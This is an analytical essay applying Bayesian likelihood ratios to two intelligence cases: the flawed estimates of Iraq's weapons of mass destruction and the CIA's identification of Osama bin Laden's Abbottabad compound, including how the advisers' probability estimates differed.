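Iraq's official denials deserved little attention. A government would deny having forbidden weapons whether or not it had them, so the denials had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The analysts had also known since the early 1990s that Iraq was trying to flood American intelligence with false information, so they had good reason to look for denial and deception, the intelligence agencies' term for a target's efforts to hide its activities and mislead observers.

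But analysts explained away very different kinds of evidence as Iraqi deception. They called the rocket explanation for the aluminium tubes a cover story and suggested that the wall contradicting Curveball's account was there to fool satellites. When Britain and the United States published claims that Iraq's drones were for spreading germs, an American memorandum warned that Iraq would probably say they were for reconnaissance or target practice. Iraq could be expected to say this whether or not it was true, and it was largely true. Most analysts also discounted specific reports that Iraq was looking for reconnaissance equipment for the drones.

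Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons left. One said Iraq would never admit this because doing so would amount to suicide in the Middle East. According to the WMD Commission, this source may have come closer to the truth than any other. Intelligence officers tended to regard such reports as disinformation, and collectors disparaged or did not pursue people who might have offered another view. Collectors were often instructed to seek material that would support what analysts already thought.

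The formula for Curveball's reports also applies to denials. If r is the probability that a source is honest and in a position to know, his denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 − r. With r at 0.3, one denial lowers an analyst's estimate that Iraq had weapons from 90 to 86 per cent, and three independent denials lower it to 76 per cent. An analyst who distrusts every one of these sources should still lower the estimate somewhat.

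However, few informants could have been worth even 0.3. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, thought that probably only six or seven senior officials had known of Saddam's decision to halt the programmes, so an honest Iraqi colonel who said there were no weapons could have been guessing. CIA nuclear analysts told the commission that they would have needed specific information from a very well-placed, reliable source to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

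The CIA may have neglected a source as senior as Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, whom French intelligence had recruited. In an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the political scientist Joshua Rovner describes how the CIA's Tyler Drumheller tried to follow up on Sabri's information. Sabri had reported through intermediaries that Iraq had no mobile germ plants and would need at least 18 to 24 months to build a crude nuclear warhead, even if it could import the material. One of Drumheller's subordinates asked for a meeting at headquarters to discuss this. Someone there refused, saying that it was no longer about intelligence but "about regime change."

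More than 1,000 technical reports on Iraqi weapons also had little influence. The agencies produced them between June 2000 and January 2003 from measurement and signature intelligence, which uses instruments to detect physical traces of an activity. None contained a definitive sign of weapons work. Few analysts understood or trusted this kind of collection. It was also hard to do in Iraq, so d may have been very low. The WMD Commission thought analysts also tended to discount the reports because they did not fit the prevailing view.

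### The possibility that nobody examined

For twelve years no US intelligence agency produced an analysis of whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons to escape sanctions, out of fear that inspectors would catch him, or for any other reason. The agencies recognised from 1991 that sanctions threatened his rule, and an estimate in December 1993 called them his "Achilles' heel". But one of that estimate's stated assumptions was that he would not fully comply with the United Nations. In June 1995 analysts considered what he might do to end the sanctions, and thought he would make a gesture to the inspectors and return to confrontation if it failed.

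The intelligence officer responsible for the Near East and South Asia told the commission that the idea was so far from analysts' understanding of Iraq that it would have been very difficult to publish, even as a red-team exercise, in which analysts are assigned to argue against the accepted view.

Leaving out the possibility that Iraq has no weapons changes what a search that finds nothing seems to mean. Suppose one analyst gives a 45 per cent chance that Iraq has badly hidden weapons, which a search would find nine times out of ten; a 45 per cent chance that it has well-hidden weapons, which a search would find one time in ten; and a 10 per cent chance that it has none. A second analyst never considers that Iraq might have none, and gives the first two possibilities 50 per cent each.

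| Possibility | First analyst, before | First analyst, after finding nothing | Second analyst, before | Second analyst, after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly hidden weapons | 45 per cent | 8 per cent | 50 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Well-hidden weapons | 45 per cent | 74 per cent | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |
| No weapons | 10 per cent | 18 per cent | not considered | not considered |

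The second analyst has used Bayes' rule correctly and concluded that Iraq is extremely good at hiding things. No number of further searches could convince this analyst that Iraq has no weapons, because the analyst gave that possibility a probability of zero at the start. The first analyst also comes to believe that Iraq is better at hiding weapons, but lowers the probability that it has them from 90 to 82 per cent.

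The example also shows why 731 inspections are not 731 independent tests. After one failed search, any remaining weapons are probably well hidden, so the next search is less likely to find them. A second failure would lower the first analyst's estimate only to 79 per cent, compared with 69 per cent if each search had an independent 50 per cent chance of success.

The WMD Commission accepted that if analysts had considered the possibility and examined Saddam's political position, they would more likely than not have concluded that he still had weapons. But policymakers would at least have known there was another explanation, and analysts might have been more suspicious of evidence such as Curveball's.

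### Why Saddam stayed ambiguous

The Iraq Survey Group later reconstructed Saddam's reasons, and the WMD Commission summarised them. Chemical weapons had helped Iraq repel Iranian mass attacks in the 1980s, and he believed that having them had helped deter the United States from marching on Baghdad in 1991. After the Gulf War he expected sanctions to be short and planned to hide part of his arsenal. But the first inspections were much more thorough than he had expected. In July 1991, afraid that inspectors would find the undeclared weapons, he ordered Kamil to destroy large numbers of them.

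Destroying the weapons did not end the sanctions, because Iraq had done it secretly and kept no adequate record. Saddam wanted the United Nations to believe he had disarmed, but he did not want Iran to know how weak he was. So Iraq cooperated to seek relief from sanctions but held back enough to leave doubts, sometimes obstructing inspectors when there was nothing incriminating to find. He also wanted to be able to resume the programmes later. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the Iraqis "never got the balance right".

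Saddam Hussein misled his own generals, among others. They were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and some senior officials still believed in March 2003 that he had a hidden arsenal. He had told them they only needed to "resist one week" before he would take over.

Saddam also misjudged what the Americans knew. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* reports that he believed the CIA was much better at spying than it was, and that he used diplomats, journalists and others to send Washington offers of better relations. The agencies dismissed such offers as public relations. It is impossible to know whether he was sincere.

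Much of this account comes from captured Iraqis, who had an interest in how their conduct looked. The excavated bombs support the story of destruction, but the account of his motives has no comparable physical evidence behind it. Fear of Iran is at least a plausible reason for a disarmed country to behave suspiciously, and taking it into account would have made the obstruction weaker evidence of weapons. If a country with weapons would obstruct inspectors 90 per cent of the time, the strength of that evidence depends on how often a disarmed country would do the same. An analyst who cannot think why it would might put the chance at 10 per cent. Obstruction is then nine times as likely from an armed country as from a disarmed one, and seeing it raises the probability of weapons from 50 per cent to 90 per cent. An analyst who has thought of Iran might put the chance at 50 per cent, which lowers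 the ratio to 1.8 and raises the probability of weapons from 50 per cent to only 64 per cent.

### Bias, a reasonable inference or political pressure

The WMD Commission blamed biased reasoning above all, because analysts had let a sensible hypothesis harden into a presumption. This explains why they treated Curveball much more generously than the people who said there were no weapons, and why analysts were already reasoning this way in the early 1990s, long before the invasion was an issue.

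Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had studied intelligence failures for the CIA, was more sympathetic to the analysts. He thought it was plausible to infer weapons from Saddam's behaviour, and that the truth would have seemed much less plausible. Better methods, he argued, would have made the agencies less certain but would not have reversed their conclusion. He still criticised how they had worked. According to James Lebovic's (2010) review of Jervis's *Why Intelligence Fails*, the book finds that analysts did not state their assumptions, consider rival explanations that fitted the same evidence, make predictions that could test their views, or look for information that might prove them wrong.

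The commission and Jervis disagree less than this suggests, since the commission also doubted that better analysis would have reached the truth. The probabilities support Jervis on the chemical and biological stocks in October 2002. An analyst who discarded the tubes, Curveball and the trucks would still have had Saddam's record, the gaps in his accounts and his treatment of inspectors, and might reasonably have kept the probability that Iraq had stocks at 75 or 80 per cent. The nuclear judgement is harder to defend this way, particularly after the inspections. In late 2000, when Saddam's history was just as bad, the same agencies had seen no major step towards a revived nuclear programme.

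In *The mother of all post-mortems* (2017), Jervis asks why neither British nor American intelligence re-examined its estimates in the final weeks before the war, when Saddam finally cooperated and the inspectors still found no programmes. He writes that more inspections could never have proved definitively that Iraq had disarmed, but that this does not explain why the estimates did not change at all. He conjectures that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers realised that war was coming whatever they said, and stopped doing serious, unbiased work. He thinks the same may be true of the British, but warns that "things that are plausible are not always true".

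Others give political pressure a larger role. Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA analyst, has argued that the case for war did not come from the intelligence agencies. The political scientist Daniel Nexon's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (Duck of Minerva, 2012) quotes Pillar's observation that the agencies' 2001 statement on worldwide threats did not mention Iraqi nuclear weapons or any chemical or biological stockpiles. The administration had not asked for the NIE and had begun its public campaign for war before the drafters wrote it.

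In his essay for FPRI, Rovner distinguishes crude bullying of analysts from indirect pressure, in which officials signal what they want to hear. He thinks indirect pressure began in the summer of 2002, when officials repeatedly asked the same questions about Iraq. Analysts had already suspected that Iraq had some weapons, but until then they had been candid about how little they knew. Afterwards they presented worst cases with much more certainty. Once the agencies had published their conclusions, they could not revise them without publicly admitting error, so the inspectors' results had no apparent effect.

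Analysts universally told the WMD Commission that pressure had not changed their judgements. The CIA's ombudsman, who investigated complaints of politicisation, also found no sign that it had, though he thought these analysts had worked under more pressure than any others in the agency's history. He believed the pressure was to produce a lot of work quickly for very senior people.

These findings are limited because the commission's mandate did not allow it to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence. It also relied heavily on asking analysts whether pressure had influenced them, and people may not notice that they have checked a welcome conclusion less carefully than an unwelcome one. The commission did find that the approaching war had encouraged analysts to assume the worst. Some analysts told it that managers at the CIA's WINPAC centre rewarded judgements that fitted the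 consensus and discouraged others. Any such problem was not peculiar to Iraq, though. In an April 2004 survey, 17 per cent of WINPAC's analysts said that managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 per cent across the CIA's analytical branch.

Timing is a better test of the effect of pressure than what analysts remember. The CIA decided in April 2001 that the tubes were for centrifuges, and the agencies had believed for years that Iraq had chemical weapons. Pressure that began in 2002 cannot explain these beliefs. It might explain why the language became much more confident that year, but some of the change has more ordinary explanations. Rovner points out that the public version of the estimate left out phrases such as "we assess". Similar phrases were also lost from the NIE's main judgements, which the commission attributed to a rushed attempt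 to reconcile the NIE with a public paper that the drafters had been preparing separately.

Jervis proposed another test. If pressure had determined what the agencies wrote, they should also have agreed with the administration that Saddam was linked to al-Qaeda's terrorism, but they never did. Jami Miscik, who ran the CIA's analytical branch, even threatened to resign over the issue. In Duck of Minerva, Nexon replies that officials choose their battles and are more likely to resist where they think they can win. He is right that the agencies' refusal on al-Qaeda does not rule out pressure over weapons. But if pressure can explain both giving way and refusing to, neither is much evidence of pressure, the same problem the analysts had with Iraqi deception.

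Many people were also clearly sincere in expecting to find weapons. David Kay, an adviser to the Iraq Survey Group, said that everyone who went into Iraq to search had thought the weapons would be easier to find (quoted in Brookings 2016). Analysts who only pretended to believe in the weapons would have had less reason to be surprised.

The CIA's behaviour after the invasion gives some support to Rovner's point about public commitments. The agency was still slow to correct itself, although it could no longer influence the decision to go to war. In late 2003 a WINPAC analyst told management that he or she had concluded Curveball was a fabricator, and an office director accused the analyst of "making waves". That analyst and a chemical weapons specialist who wanted to publish a reassessment both told the WMD Commission that they then had to leave WINPAC. Managers worried about how a reversal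 would look to the CIA's leaders and the administration. They had a better reason for delay in wanting to wait for the search of Iraq, but the search group reported in the autumn of 2004, and by March 2005 WINPAC had still not published a reassessment of Iraq's biological weapons programme.

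## The Abbottabad compound: the clues and the explanations they had to beat

Analysts looking for Osama bin Laden had to find a man they knew existed, whereas analysts studying Iraq had to decide whether weapons existed in a country they already knew to watch. Bin Laden escaped from Tora Bora, his mountain base in eastern Afghanistan, in December 2001, and for more than eight years nobody in the US government had a good idea where he had gone.

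Reuters' *The bin Laden kill plan* (2011) dates the hunt from November 1998, when bin Laden was indicted over the bombing of American embassies in East Africa, and describes thirteen years of missteps and changes of course. The many reports about him included claims that he had died of typhoid, that he was buried in Iran, and that he was in the Afghan province of Ghor. According to Bowden's *The Hunt For "Geronimo"*, Admiral Bill McRaven, who led the military's special operations command, thought little of a possible new lead when he heard about it, because none of the earlier "Elvis sightings" had come to anything.

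Genuine evidence could also mislead. In December 2005 a senior member of al-Qaeda wrote to a colleague in Iraq, telling him to send messengers to meet the leadership in Waziristan, in Pakistan's tribal belt. American officials judged the letter authentic, and it fitted the common view that bin Laden was in the mountains, but he had moved to Abbottabad that summer. Other leaders were probably in Waziristan, so al-Qaeda would have sent messengers there whether or not bin Laden was there too.

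### Picking out one courier

Bin Laden avoided telephones and the internet, so couriers had to carry the letters and recordings he kept sending out. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the CIA team hunting him had always regarded these couriers as his weak point. Attempts to trace the recordings back to him always ended a step or two short of his inner circle. By 2005 many people at the CIA thought the hunt had stalled. According to *Behind the Hunt for Bin Laden*, the agency then reorganised its counterterrorism work and sent more officers to Pakistan and Afghanistan.

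The courier who eventually led the CIA to the compound was a Pakistani born in Kuwait, whom al-Qaeda members called Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 2014 study of the CIA's secret detention programme, by the end of 2002 the agency was already monitoring a phone number and an email address linked to him. Several prisoners held by foreign governments had also described him, and one said that he "traveled frequently" to meet bin Laden.

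The CIA disagreed with the committee about the value of this material. Its reply, *Information on the Courier that Led to the UBL Operation* (2014), argues that the early reports could not distinguish al-Kuwaiti from many other associates of bin Laden. Many members of al-Qaeda could visit bin Laden before September 2001, and the agency thought the prisoner's remark about frequent travel referred to that period. If so, the prisoner would have been nearly as likely to say it about a man who had since lost touch with bin Laden as about one who was still with him. Al-Kuwaiti had also stopped using the phone number and the email address in 2002.

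The CIA and the committee also disagree about which prisoner made al-Kuwaiti stand out. The CIA credits Ammar al-Baluchi, who was subjected to what the agency called enhanced techniques and then said that al-Kuwaiti carried bin Laden's messages. The committee credits Hassan Ghul, who said in January 2004, before interrogators had used any such techniques on him, that it was "well known" that bin Laden was always with al-Kuwaiti.

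Neither man's account was strong evidence. Al-Baluchi said in May 2003 that he had made up information under interrogation the day before, and in January 2004 he retracted his claim that al-Kuwaiti was a courier. Ghul was repeating what people in al-Qaeda believed and adding his own guesses. The committee cannot determine how much the other sources contributed, because the CIA gave it more than six million pages about detainees but no direct access to most other intelligence, such as intercepts and reports from informants.

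Two more senior prisoners played down al-Kuwaiti's importance. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, said al-Kuwaiti had married in 2002 and was not a courier. Abu Faraj al-Libi, al-Qaeda's third in command until his capture in 2005, "swore to God" that he did not know al-Kuwaiti. A 2007 CIA study concluded that both were probably trying to protect bin Laden.

This resembles the reasoning about Iraq, where analysts also dismissed denials as deception, but here they had separate reasons to think the denials were false. An email address linked to al-Kuwaiti was on a laptop that Mohammed had apparently used, and both Ghul and al-Baluchi said that al-Kuwaiti had worked for al-Libi. Al-Libi had little reason to deny knowing a former assistant who no longer mattered. If he would do so 60 per cent of the time to protect an important courier and 10 per cent of the time otherwise,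 his denial has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of al-Kuwaiti being an important courier. Mohammed's story was weaker evidence, because he would have said the same thing if al-Kuwaiti really had retired to family life.

A CIA report of September 2005 warned of the opposite kind of lie, that prisoners might be inventing couriers to distract their interrogators. Al-Libi had named a different man as his link to bin Laden, and no other CIA reporting supported his claim.

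### From a nickname to a house

The CIA could not find al-Kuwaiti by his nickname alone. One prisoner gave part of what he thought was al-Kuwaiti's real name and said the man had died in 2001. He had confused al-Kuwaiti with a dead brother, but the name still led the CIA to the right family. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, began monitoring calls and emails between the family and anyone in Pakistan, and from these the CIA learned the courier's full name, Ibrahim Saeed Ahmed.

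In February and September 2009, analysts compared recordings from the phone number the courier had used in 2001 and 2002 with new recordings of a man in a particular part of Pakistan. They concluded that the voices probably belonged to the same person.

In 2010 an old friend telephoned al-Kuwaiti and asked what he was doing. He replied, "I'm back with the people I was with before," according to Bob Woodward's Washington Post account, carried in Newsday's *Phone call led U.S. to bin Laden compound*. After a pause the friend said, "May God facilitate." The call gave American intelligence al-Kuwaiti's mobile number. In July, according to The Week's *'We got him'*, Pakistanis working for the CIA came up behind his white Suzuki near Peshawar and wrote down the licence plate. The 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *The President Considers* mentions a picture of a rhinoceros on the car's spare wheel, which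 must have made the car easier to follow. In August al-Kuwaiti led the CIA's team to the compound in Abbottabad.

*The Killing of Osama bin Laden*, Seymour Hersh's article in the London Review of Books, gives a rival account. Hersh writes that in August 2010 a former Pakistani intelligence officer offered to tell the CIA where bin Laden was for the reward, and passed a lie-detector test. If Hersh is right, the case was much less circumstantial than officials said. His account relies largely on unnamed sources, but so do most press accounts of the courier trail. The voice comparisons are better evidence because they appear in CIA records cited by the Senate committee, which disputed much of what the agency had said about the hunt. They don't rule out a later tip, but they show that the CIA was already close to the courier a year before the supposed offer.

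### What the watchers saw

The White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials*, held within hours of the raid, and the accounts by Bowden and Woodward describe much the same observations:

- The plot was about eight times the size of its neighbours', with walls 12 to 18 feet high and barbed wire on top. The main house had few outward-facing windows, and a seven-foot wall screened its third-floor terrace.
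- The property had no telephone line or internet connection.
- The residents burned their rubbish, while the neighbours put theirs out for collection.
- Al-Kuwaiti and his brother lived there under false names. They told relatives that they lived somewhere else, and they drove for about 90 minutes before even putting a battery in a mobile phone.
- A third family lived on the upper floors and never left the compound. Neighbours who knew the brothers did not know about it.
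- On most days a man walked back and forth in the courtyard for an hour or two. Analysts called him "the pacer".

Officials added that the brothers had no apparent source of wealth to explain a property worth about $1 million. Local estate agents later valued it at $250,000, but even that smaller sum had no apparent source.

### Four explanations

Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that much of this evidence also fitted another prominent terrorist, a drug dealer or some other rich recluse. President Obama thought the occupant might be an Afghan warlord, or a drug dealer from the Gulf with a mistress or second family.

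The table gives invented probabilities for each clue under each explanation. Readers may prefer other figures, but the comparison between columns is what matters.

| Clue | Bin Laden | Another al-Qaeda leader | Criminal | Wealthy recluse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High walls and few windows | 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 80 per cent | 80 per cent |
| No phone line, and mobiles switched on only far away | 90 per cent | 80 per cent | 20 per cent | 2 per cent |
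| Burned rubbish | 80 per cent | 80 per cent | 40 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Host is bin Laden's old courier, who is back with his former associates | 20 per cent | 5 per cent | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Hidden family resembling bin Laden's | 50 per cent | 5 per cent | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Tall man who walks in the courtyard | 80 per cent | 40 per cent | 40 per cent | 40 per cent |

The walls were the compound's most striking feature, but they were almost useless for identifying its occupant. A White House official called the place "extraordinarily unique", but McRaven, whose troops had been raiding similar compounds for years, often a dozen or more in a night, found it unremarkable as a target. Al-Kuwaiti also gave local people an innocent explanation for the walls, saying he was a money changer who had made enemies in the business.

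That story did not explain the telephones, because a money changer afraid of robbers has no reason to drive for an hour and a half before switching on his mobile. This habit was strong evidence that the household was hiding from electronic surveillance. The White House official said that the brothers' caution had reinforced the belief that the CIA was on the right track. This was reasonable, because the watchers had seen people take unusual precautions. But any al-Qaeda leader would have needed the same precautions, so they were little help in identifying which one was upstairs.

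Al-Kuwaiti's history was the strongest evidence against the criminal and recluse explanations. Multiplied together, the ratios in the table favour bin Laden over a criminal by about 4,000 to 1. That is too high, because a criminal who avoids telephones is also more likely to burn his rubbish. But the courier clue alone contributes a factor of 20, which may be too low, because few drug dealers can have lodged with a man who had once carried bin Laden's messages.

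A much more serious rival explanation was that the occupant was another al-Qaeda leader. Suppose ten others might have needed such a hideout, each as likely as bin Laden to be the occupant before anyone looked at the clues. The odds for bin Laden start at 1 to 10. The walls and the rubbish don't change them. The telephones multiply them by 1.125, the courier by 4 and the tall man by 2, which brings them to 0.9 to 1, or a probability of 47 per cent. The resemblance between the families multiplies the odds by 10, to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent.

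Identifying bin Laden therefore depended heavily on how well the hidden family matched his. A CIA team watched the compound from a nearby house and counted the laundry on the line. By December 2010 the agency thought the hidden family was three wives, a young man and ten or more children, which matched the relatives it believed might be with bin Laden. Few other men on the list probably had such a household.

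But the CIA was uncertain both about who would be living with bin Laden and about who was living in the compound. Its expectations came partly from prisoners, two of whom had guessed that his youngest wife was with him, and its head count came partly from the laundry. This imprecision made a match easier to find. If the resemblance was only three times as likely with bin Laden as with another leader, the probability that he was there comes to 73 per cent instead of 90.

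Bin Laden's family might also have been living in the house without him, a possibility that none of the four columns covers. The wives and children fit that explanation perfectly. Only the man seen pacing could count against it, and he was the hardest person in the compound to identify.

### The evidence nobody could get

Overhead cameras took good pictures of the pacer but never showed his face clearly. The White House asked the government's satellite imagery agency to work out his height from the pictures. According to Woodward, the agency estimated that he was between 5 feet 8 inches and 6 feet 8 inches tall. Bin Laden was at least 6 feet 4. emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011), a blog post on Woodward's account, attributes the wide range to the lack of known measurements for the compound's windows and walls. Many men would fit that range, so the table may overstate the value of the estimate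 by making it twice as likely for bin Laden as for someone else.

John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, found the man pacing in the compound more persuasive than any other clue. He had seen drone footage of bin Laden from 2000 and thought he recognised the walk. He may have been right, but he already knew who the man was supposed to be. A better test would have been to show him several tall men walking, without saying which one lived in Abbottabad, and ask him which was bin Laden.

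The CIA also tried to obtain DNA from the children in the compound. It worked with a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, on a fake vaccination campaign in the town, and hoped to compare the children's samples with one from bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. It is unclear whether the campaign produced a sample from the family. A match would have shown that the children were bin Laden's relatives, but not that he was living with them.

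The NSA's equipment could not pick up voices inside the main house. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, told Obama it was too risky to send in a spy or move electronic devices closer. If the residents had noticed, they would probably have fled, and the CIA would have lost its best lead since Tora Bora.

There was no photograph of bin Laden's face, no recording of his voice and no DNA match. But attempts to get such proof were so unlikely to succeed, even if he was there, that their failure was only slight evidence against his presence. Similarly, inspectors in Iraq could easily have missed small, well-hidden weapons stocks, so finding none was only slight evidence that none existed.

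### One identification behind every clue

The clues came from cameras, intercepts, neighbours and prisoners, so they looked more independent than they were. Each pointed to bin Laden only if the owner of the house was his courier, al-Kuwaiti. With any other owner, the tall man, large family and high walls would have been signs of an eccentric household in a prosperous Pakistani town.

Suppose an analyst would be 90 per cent sure that bin Laden was in the compound if the householder was the courier al-Kuwaiti, and would give it almost no chance if he was somebody else. An analyst who is 95 per cent sure that the householder was al-Kuwaiti should then put the probability that bin Laden was there at about 86 per cent. One who is only 70 per cent sure should put it at 63 per cent.

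Curveball had been in the same position, since most of the case for mobile germ plants depended on his honesty. But the CIA had checked al-Kuwaiti's identity in several independent ways. Besides the voice comparisons, it had a prisoner's statement that al-Kuwaiti mixed Pakistani words with his Arabic, and the man in Abbottabad had a speech impediment that made him sound as if he were mixing two languages. Another prisoner had said that al-Kuwaiti's first child was a daughter, born around 2002, which matched the CIA's information about the people in the compound.

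Suppose the voice comparison was 20 times as likely to match if he was the right man than if he was not, the description of his speech 5 times as likely, and his daughter's age 3 times as likely. Multiplied together, these give a ratio of 300, so an analyst who started with odds of 1 to 20 that the identification was correct should end at 15 to 1, or 94 per cent. A daughter of the right age proves little and a prisoner's description of an accent is vague, but both clues were valuable because they were independent of each other and of the recordings.

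Whether he still worked for al-Qaeda was less certain. The direct evidence was his remark to his friend, which was published in two slightly different English versions, and he didn't say who "the people" were. The friend's reply suggests he thought the remark meant something serious. The false names and telephone precautions independently supported that reading.

### How small was the body of evidence?

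There was plenty of evidence about the courier, al-Kuwaiti, although people often describe the Abbottabad evidence as sparse, as it was for the man upstairs. The CIA counted 25 prisoners who had talked about al-Kuwaiti, and the Senate committee found others missing from that count. The NSA had monitored his family's communications, and the agency had spent at least four years looking for him. As early as October 2003, two prisoners denied knowing anything about al-Qaeda using Abbottabad as a safe haven. The White House told reporters that the assessment rested on "a large body of reporting from multiple sources".

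The clues the president saw in 2011 were therefore what remained after years of discarding other leads. This selection is risky because anyone who examines enough false leads will eventually find one that looks convincing by chance. Suppose the CIA had followed 200 false leads over the decade, and each had a 1 per cent chance of looking as convincing as Abbottabad. It should have expected two false leads to look that convincing, while at most one lead could be right.

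Nothing between Tora Bora and 2010 had looked as good to the team, which suggests that false leads rarely became so convincing and that the 1 per cent in the example is too high. The evidence is also stronger because the CIA followed a courier to the compound and only afterwards found a hidden family there. If analysts had instead searched satellite pictures of Pakistan for suspicious houses, they could have chosen this one because of its walls, and the walls could not then have served as confirmation.

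Some of what the analysts found also matched descriptions they already had. Prisoners had said that bin Laden kept few bodyguards, would not leave the house, seldom moved and relied on a few local men for messages and chores. A description recorded years before anyone had seen the compound is better evidence than one put together afterward. But the files contained plenty of other descriptions, and it is easy to remember only the accurate ones. In January 2004 Ghul guessed that bin Laden was living in a house with a family somewhere in Pakistan, with one or two people for security, but he also guessed that the house was in the Peshawar area.

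## How likely was it that bin Laden was there? The estimates from 30 to 95 per cent

In March 2011 President Obama asked several advisers how likely it was that bin Laden was in the compound. Their answers differed widely, although the intelligence had been under review since August 2010. Time's *How It Went Down* counts 40 intelligence reviews between then and April 2011, which looked in particular at whether the man in Abbottabad was somebody else.

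### Who gave which number

The best-known figures come from Bowden's book, and Friedman and Zeckhauser rely on them. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden, whom reporters call John, went as high as 95 per cent. Morell said 60. Most people said about 80, and some said 40 or even 30.

Other accounts differ, particularly about John. Kompas (2011), a profile published two months after the raid, says he rated his confidence "as high as 80 percent". An NPR report, WUSF's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words*, says that Bowden and another author, Peter Bergen, put him at 90 or 95 per cent. He may have given different answers on different days, since Panetta often ended meetings by asking everyone how sure they were. But once people know the answer, they also tend to remember having been surer than they were, and the earlier account gives the lower figure.

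Another CIA analyst, who travelled to Afghanistan with the raiding force, told the troops she was "one hundred percent" sure, according to The New York Review of Books. In Woodward's report, which emptywheel quotes, several assessments were 60 to 80 per cent, while Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, put the chance at about 40. McRaven told CBS News nearly ten years later that he had thought the chance was at least 60 per cent.

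Obama told his advisers "This is 50-50", according to Bowden (2012), in *The point of the spear*. A week after the raid he called it "a 55/45 situation" on television, The Washington Times reported. In an interview quoted by Perry in *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*, Robert Gates, the defence secretary, remembers Obama saying "a 50/50 crapshoot any way you look at it". That remark could refer to the whole operation as well as to whether bin Laden was there.

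Documents are unlikely to settle these differences. The Combating Terrorism Center notes that officials wrote down little about the raid in order to keep it secret, and that McRaven warned that personal accounts, including his own, may blur the details.

### The red teams

Morell told CBS News that the CIA challenged the case with two red teams. In the first, the analysts working on the compound asked themselves what else could explain the clues. They came up with five or six alternatives, according to Kompas, but always found bin Laden's presence the best explanation. For the second, the head of the CIA's counterterrorism centre brought in four analysts he trusted from outside the centre. They thought bin Laden was there but were less confident than the first team.

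Friedman and Zeckhauser say that the lowest estimate given to the president, 30 or 40 per cent, came from a red team told to be sceptical. This is hard to reconcile with Morell's account, because people who thought bin Laden was in the compound should have put the chance above 50 per cent. One of the four may have been much more doubtful than the others, or the low figure may have come from a separate review. Leiter, who gave a similar number, did not work for the CIA.

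Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the president should have discounted the red team's figure because its members had deliberately slanted it downwards. Friedman told NPR that by settling on 50-50, Obama in effect gave the most weight to the least credible estimates. If so, the red team mainly lowered the president's estimate, although it had no new evidence against bin Laden's presence. A better use of such a team is to look for an explanation that the others have missed. An estimate of 40 per cent from people trying to find flaws in a case is more encouraging than the same estimate from a neutral reviewer.

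### Why the same clues gave different numbers

Friedman and Zeckhauser list three reasons why analysts disagree: their information, their methods and their prior assumptions. Morell thought everyone had the same intelligence, which would leave methods and assumptions. The red team's instructions gave it a different method. An analyst's career can also affect how they weigh a clue, since someone who has spent years working with informants may trust a prisoner's story more than an intercepted call.

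Different priors can explain much of the spread in the estimates. Suppose everyone agrees that the clues, taken together, have a likelihood ratio of 20. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 20 that a lead like this is right will end at even odds, or 50 per cent. Someone who starts at 1 to 2 will end at 10 to 1, or 91 per cent. The table works backwards from the advisers' figures. The second column shows where each adviser must have started if the ratio was 20, and the third shows how strong the clues must have been if everyone started at 1 to 20.

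| Final estimate | Starting probability, if the ratio is 20 | Ratio needed, if the starting odds are 1 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 3 per cent | 13 |
| 60 per cent | 7 per cent | 30 |
| 80 per cent | 17 per cent | 80 |
| 95 per cent | 49 per cent | 380 |

An adviser who estimated 40 per cent was therefore not necessarily dismissing the clues. When somebody at a White House meeting said that 40 per cent was a low chance of success, Leiter replied that it was "38 percent better than we have ever had before." Taken literally, which he probably did not intend, this means no earlier lead had more than a 2 per cent chance of success. To raise the probability from 2 per cent to 40, the clues would have to be about 33 times as likely if bin Laden was there as if he was not.

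Experience gave some officials good reason to start from a low probability. McRaven recalled sending a helicopter to 14,200 feet in the Hindu Kush because somebody had reported bin Laden there. Kompas reports that people who had been present for operations that went wrong were less sure than John. In December 2009, a supposed informant on al-Qaeda's leaders blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan, killing seven of the agency's people.

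According to Friedman, Morell told Obama that he was putting his figure a bit low because he remembered the Iraq weapons assessment and knew how easy it was to be too optimistic when piecing evidence together. Friedman and Zeckhauser think this could be either an unrelated experience influencing him too much or a useful correction to natural overconfidence.

Morell could reasonably have lowered his estimate because of Iraq, as some invented numbers show. Suppose he thought there was a 90 per cent chance that bin Laden was there if the analysts' reasoning was sound, and a 20 per cent chance if it contained a mistake that nobody had noticed. If he put the chance of such a mistake at 10 per cent, his overall estimate would be 83 per cent. If the experience of Iraq led him to put it at 40 per cent, his estimate would be 62 per cent. The chance he gave to a mistake should depend on how thoroughly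 people had looked for one, so each review that found none should have raised his overall estimate a little.

An estimate can also be lowered twice for the same reason. If Morell had already lowered his because of Iraq, and the president then lowered all the estimates because intelligence agencies are sometimes wrong, Iraq counted twice against the Abbottabad case.

### What a range amounts to

Friedman and Zeckhauser think the president should have received a single figure. They start with one analyst who has heard estimates of 40 and 80 per cent and finds them equally believable. This is like choosing between two urns that look the same from outside, when 40 per cent of the marbles in one are red and 80 per cent in the other. The chance of drawing a red marble is

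½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.60

An official who hears only "between 40 and 80 per cent" should act as he would on 60 per cent. If an analyst gave that range without favouring either end and then said 50 per cent, he would contradict himself by treating the 40 per cent estimate as more believable than the 80.

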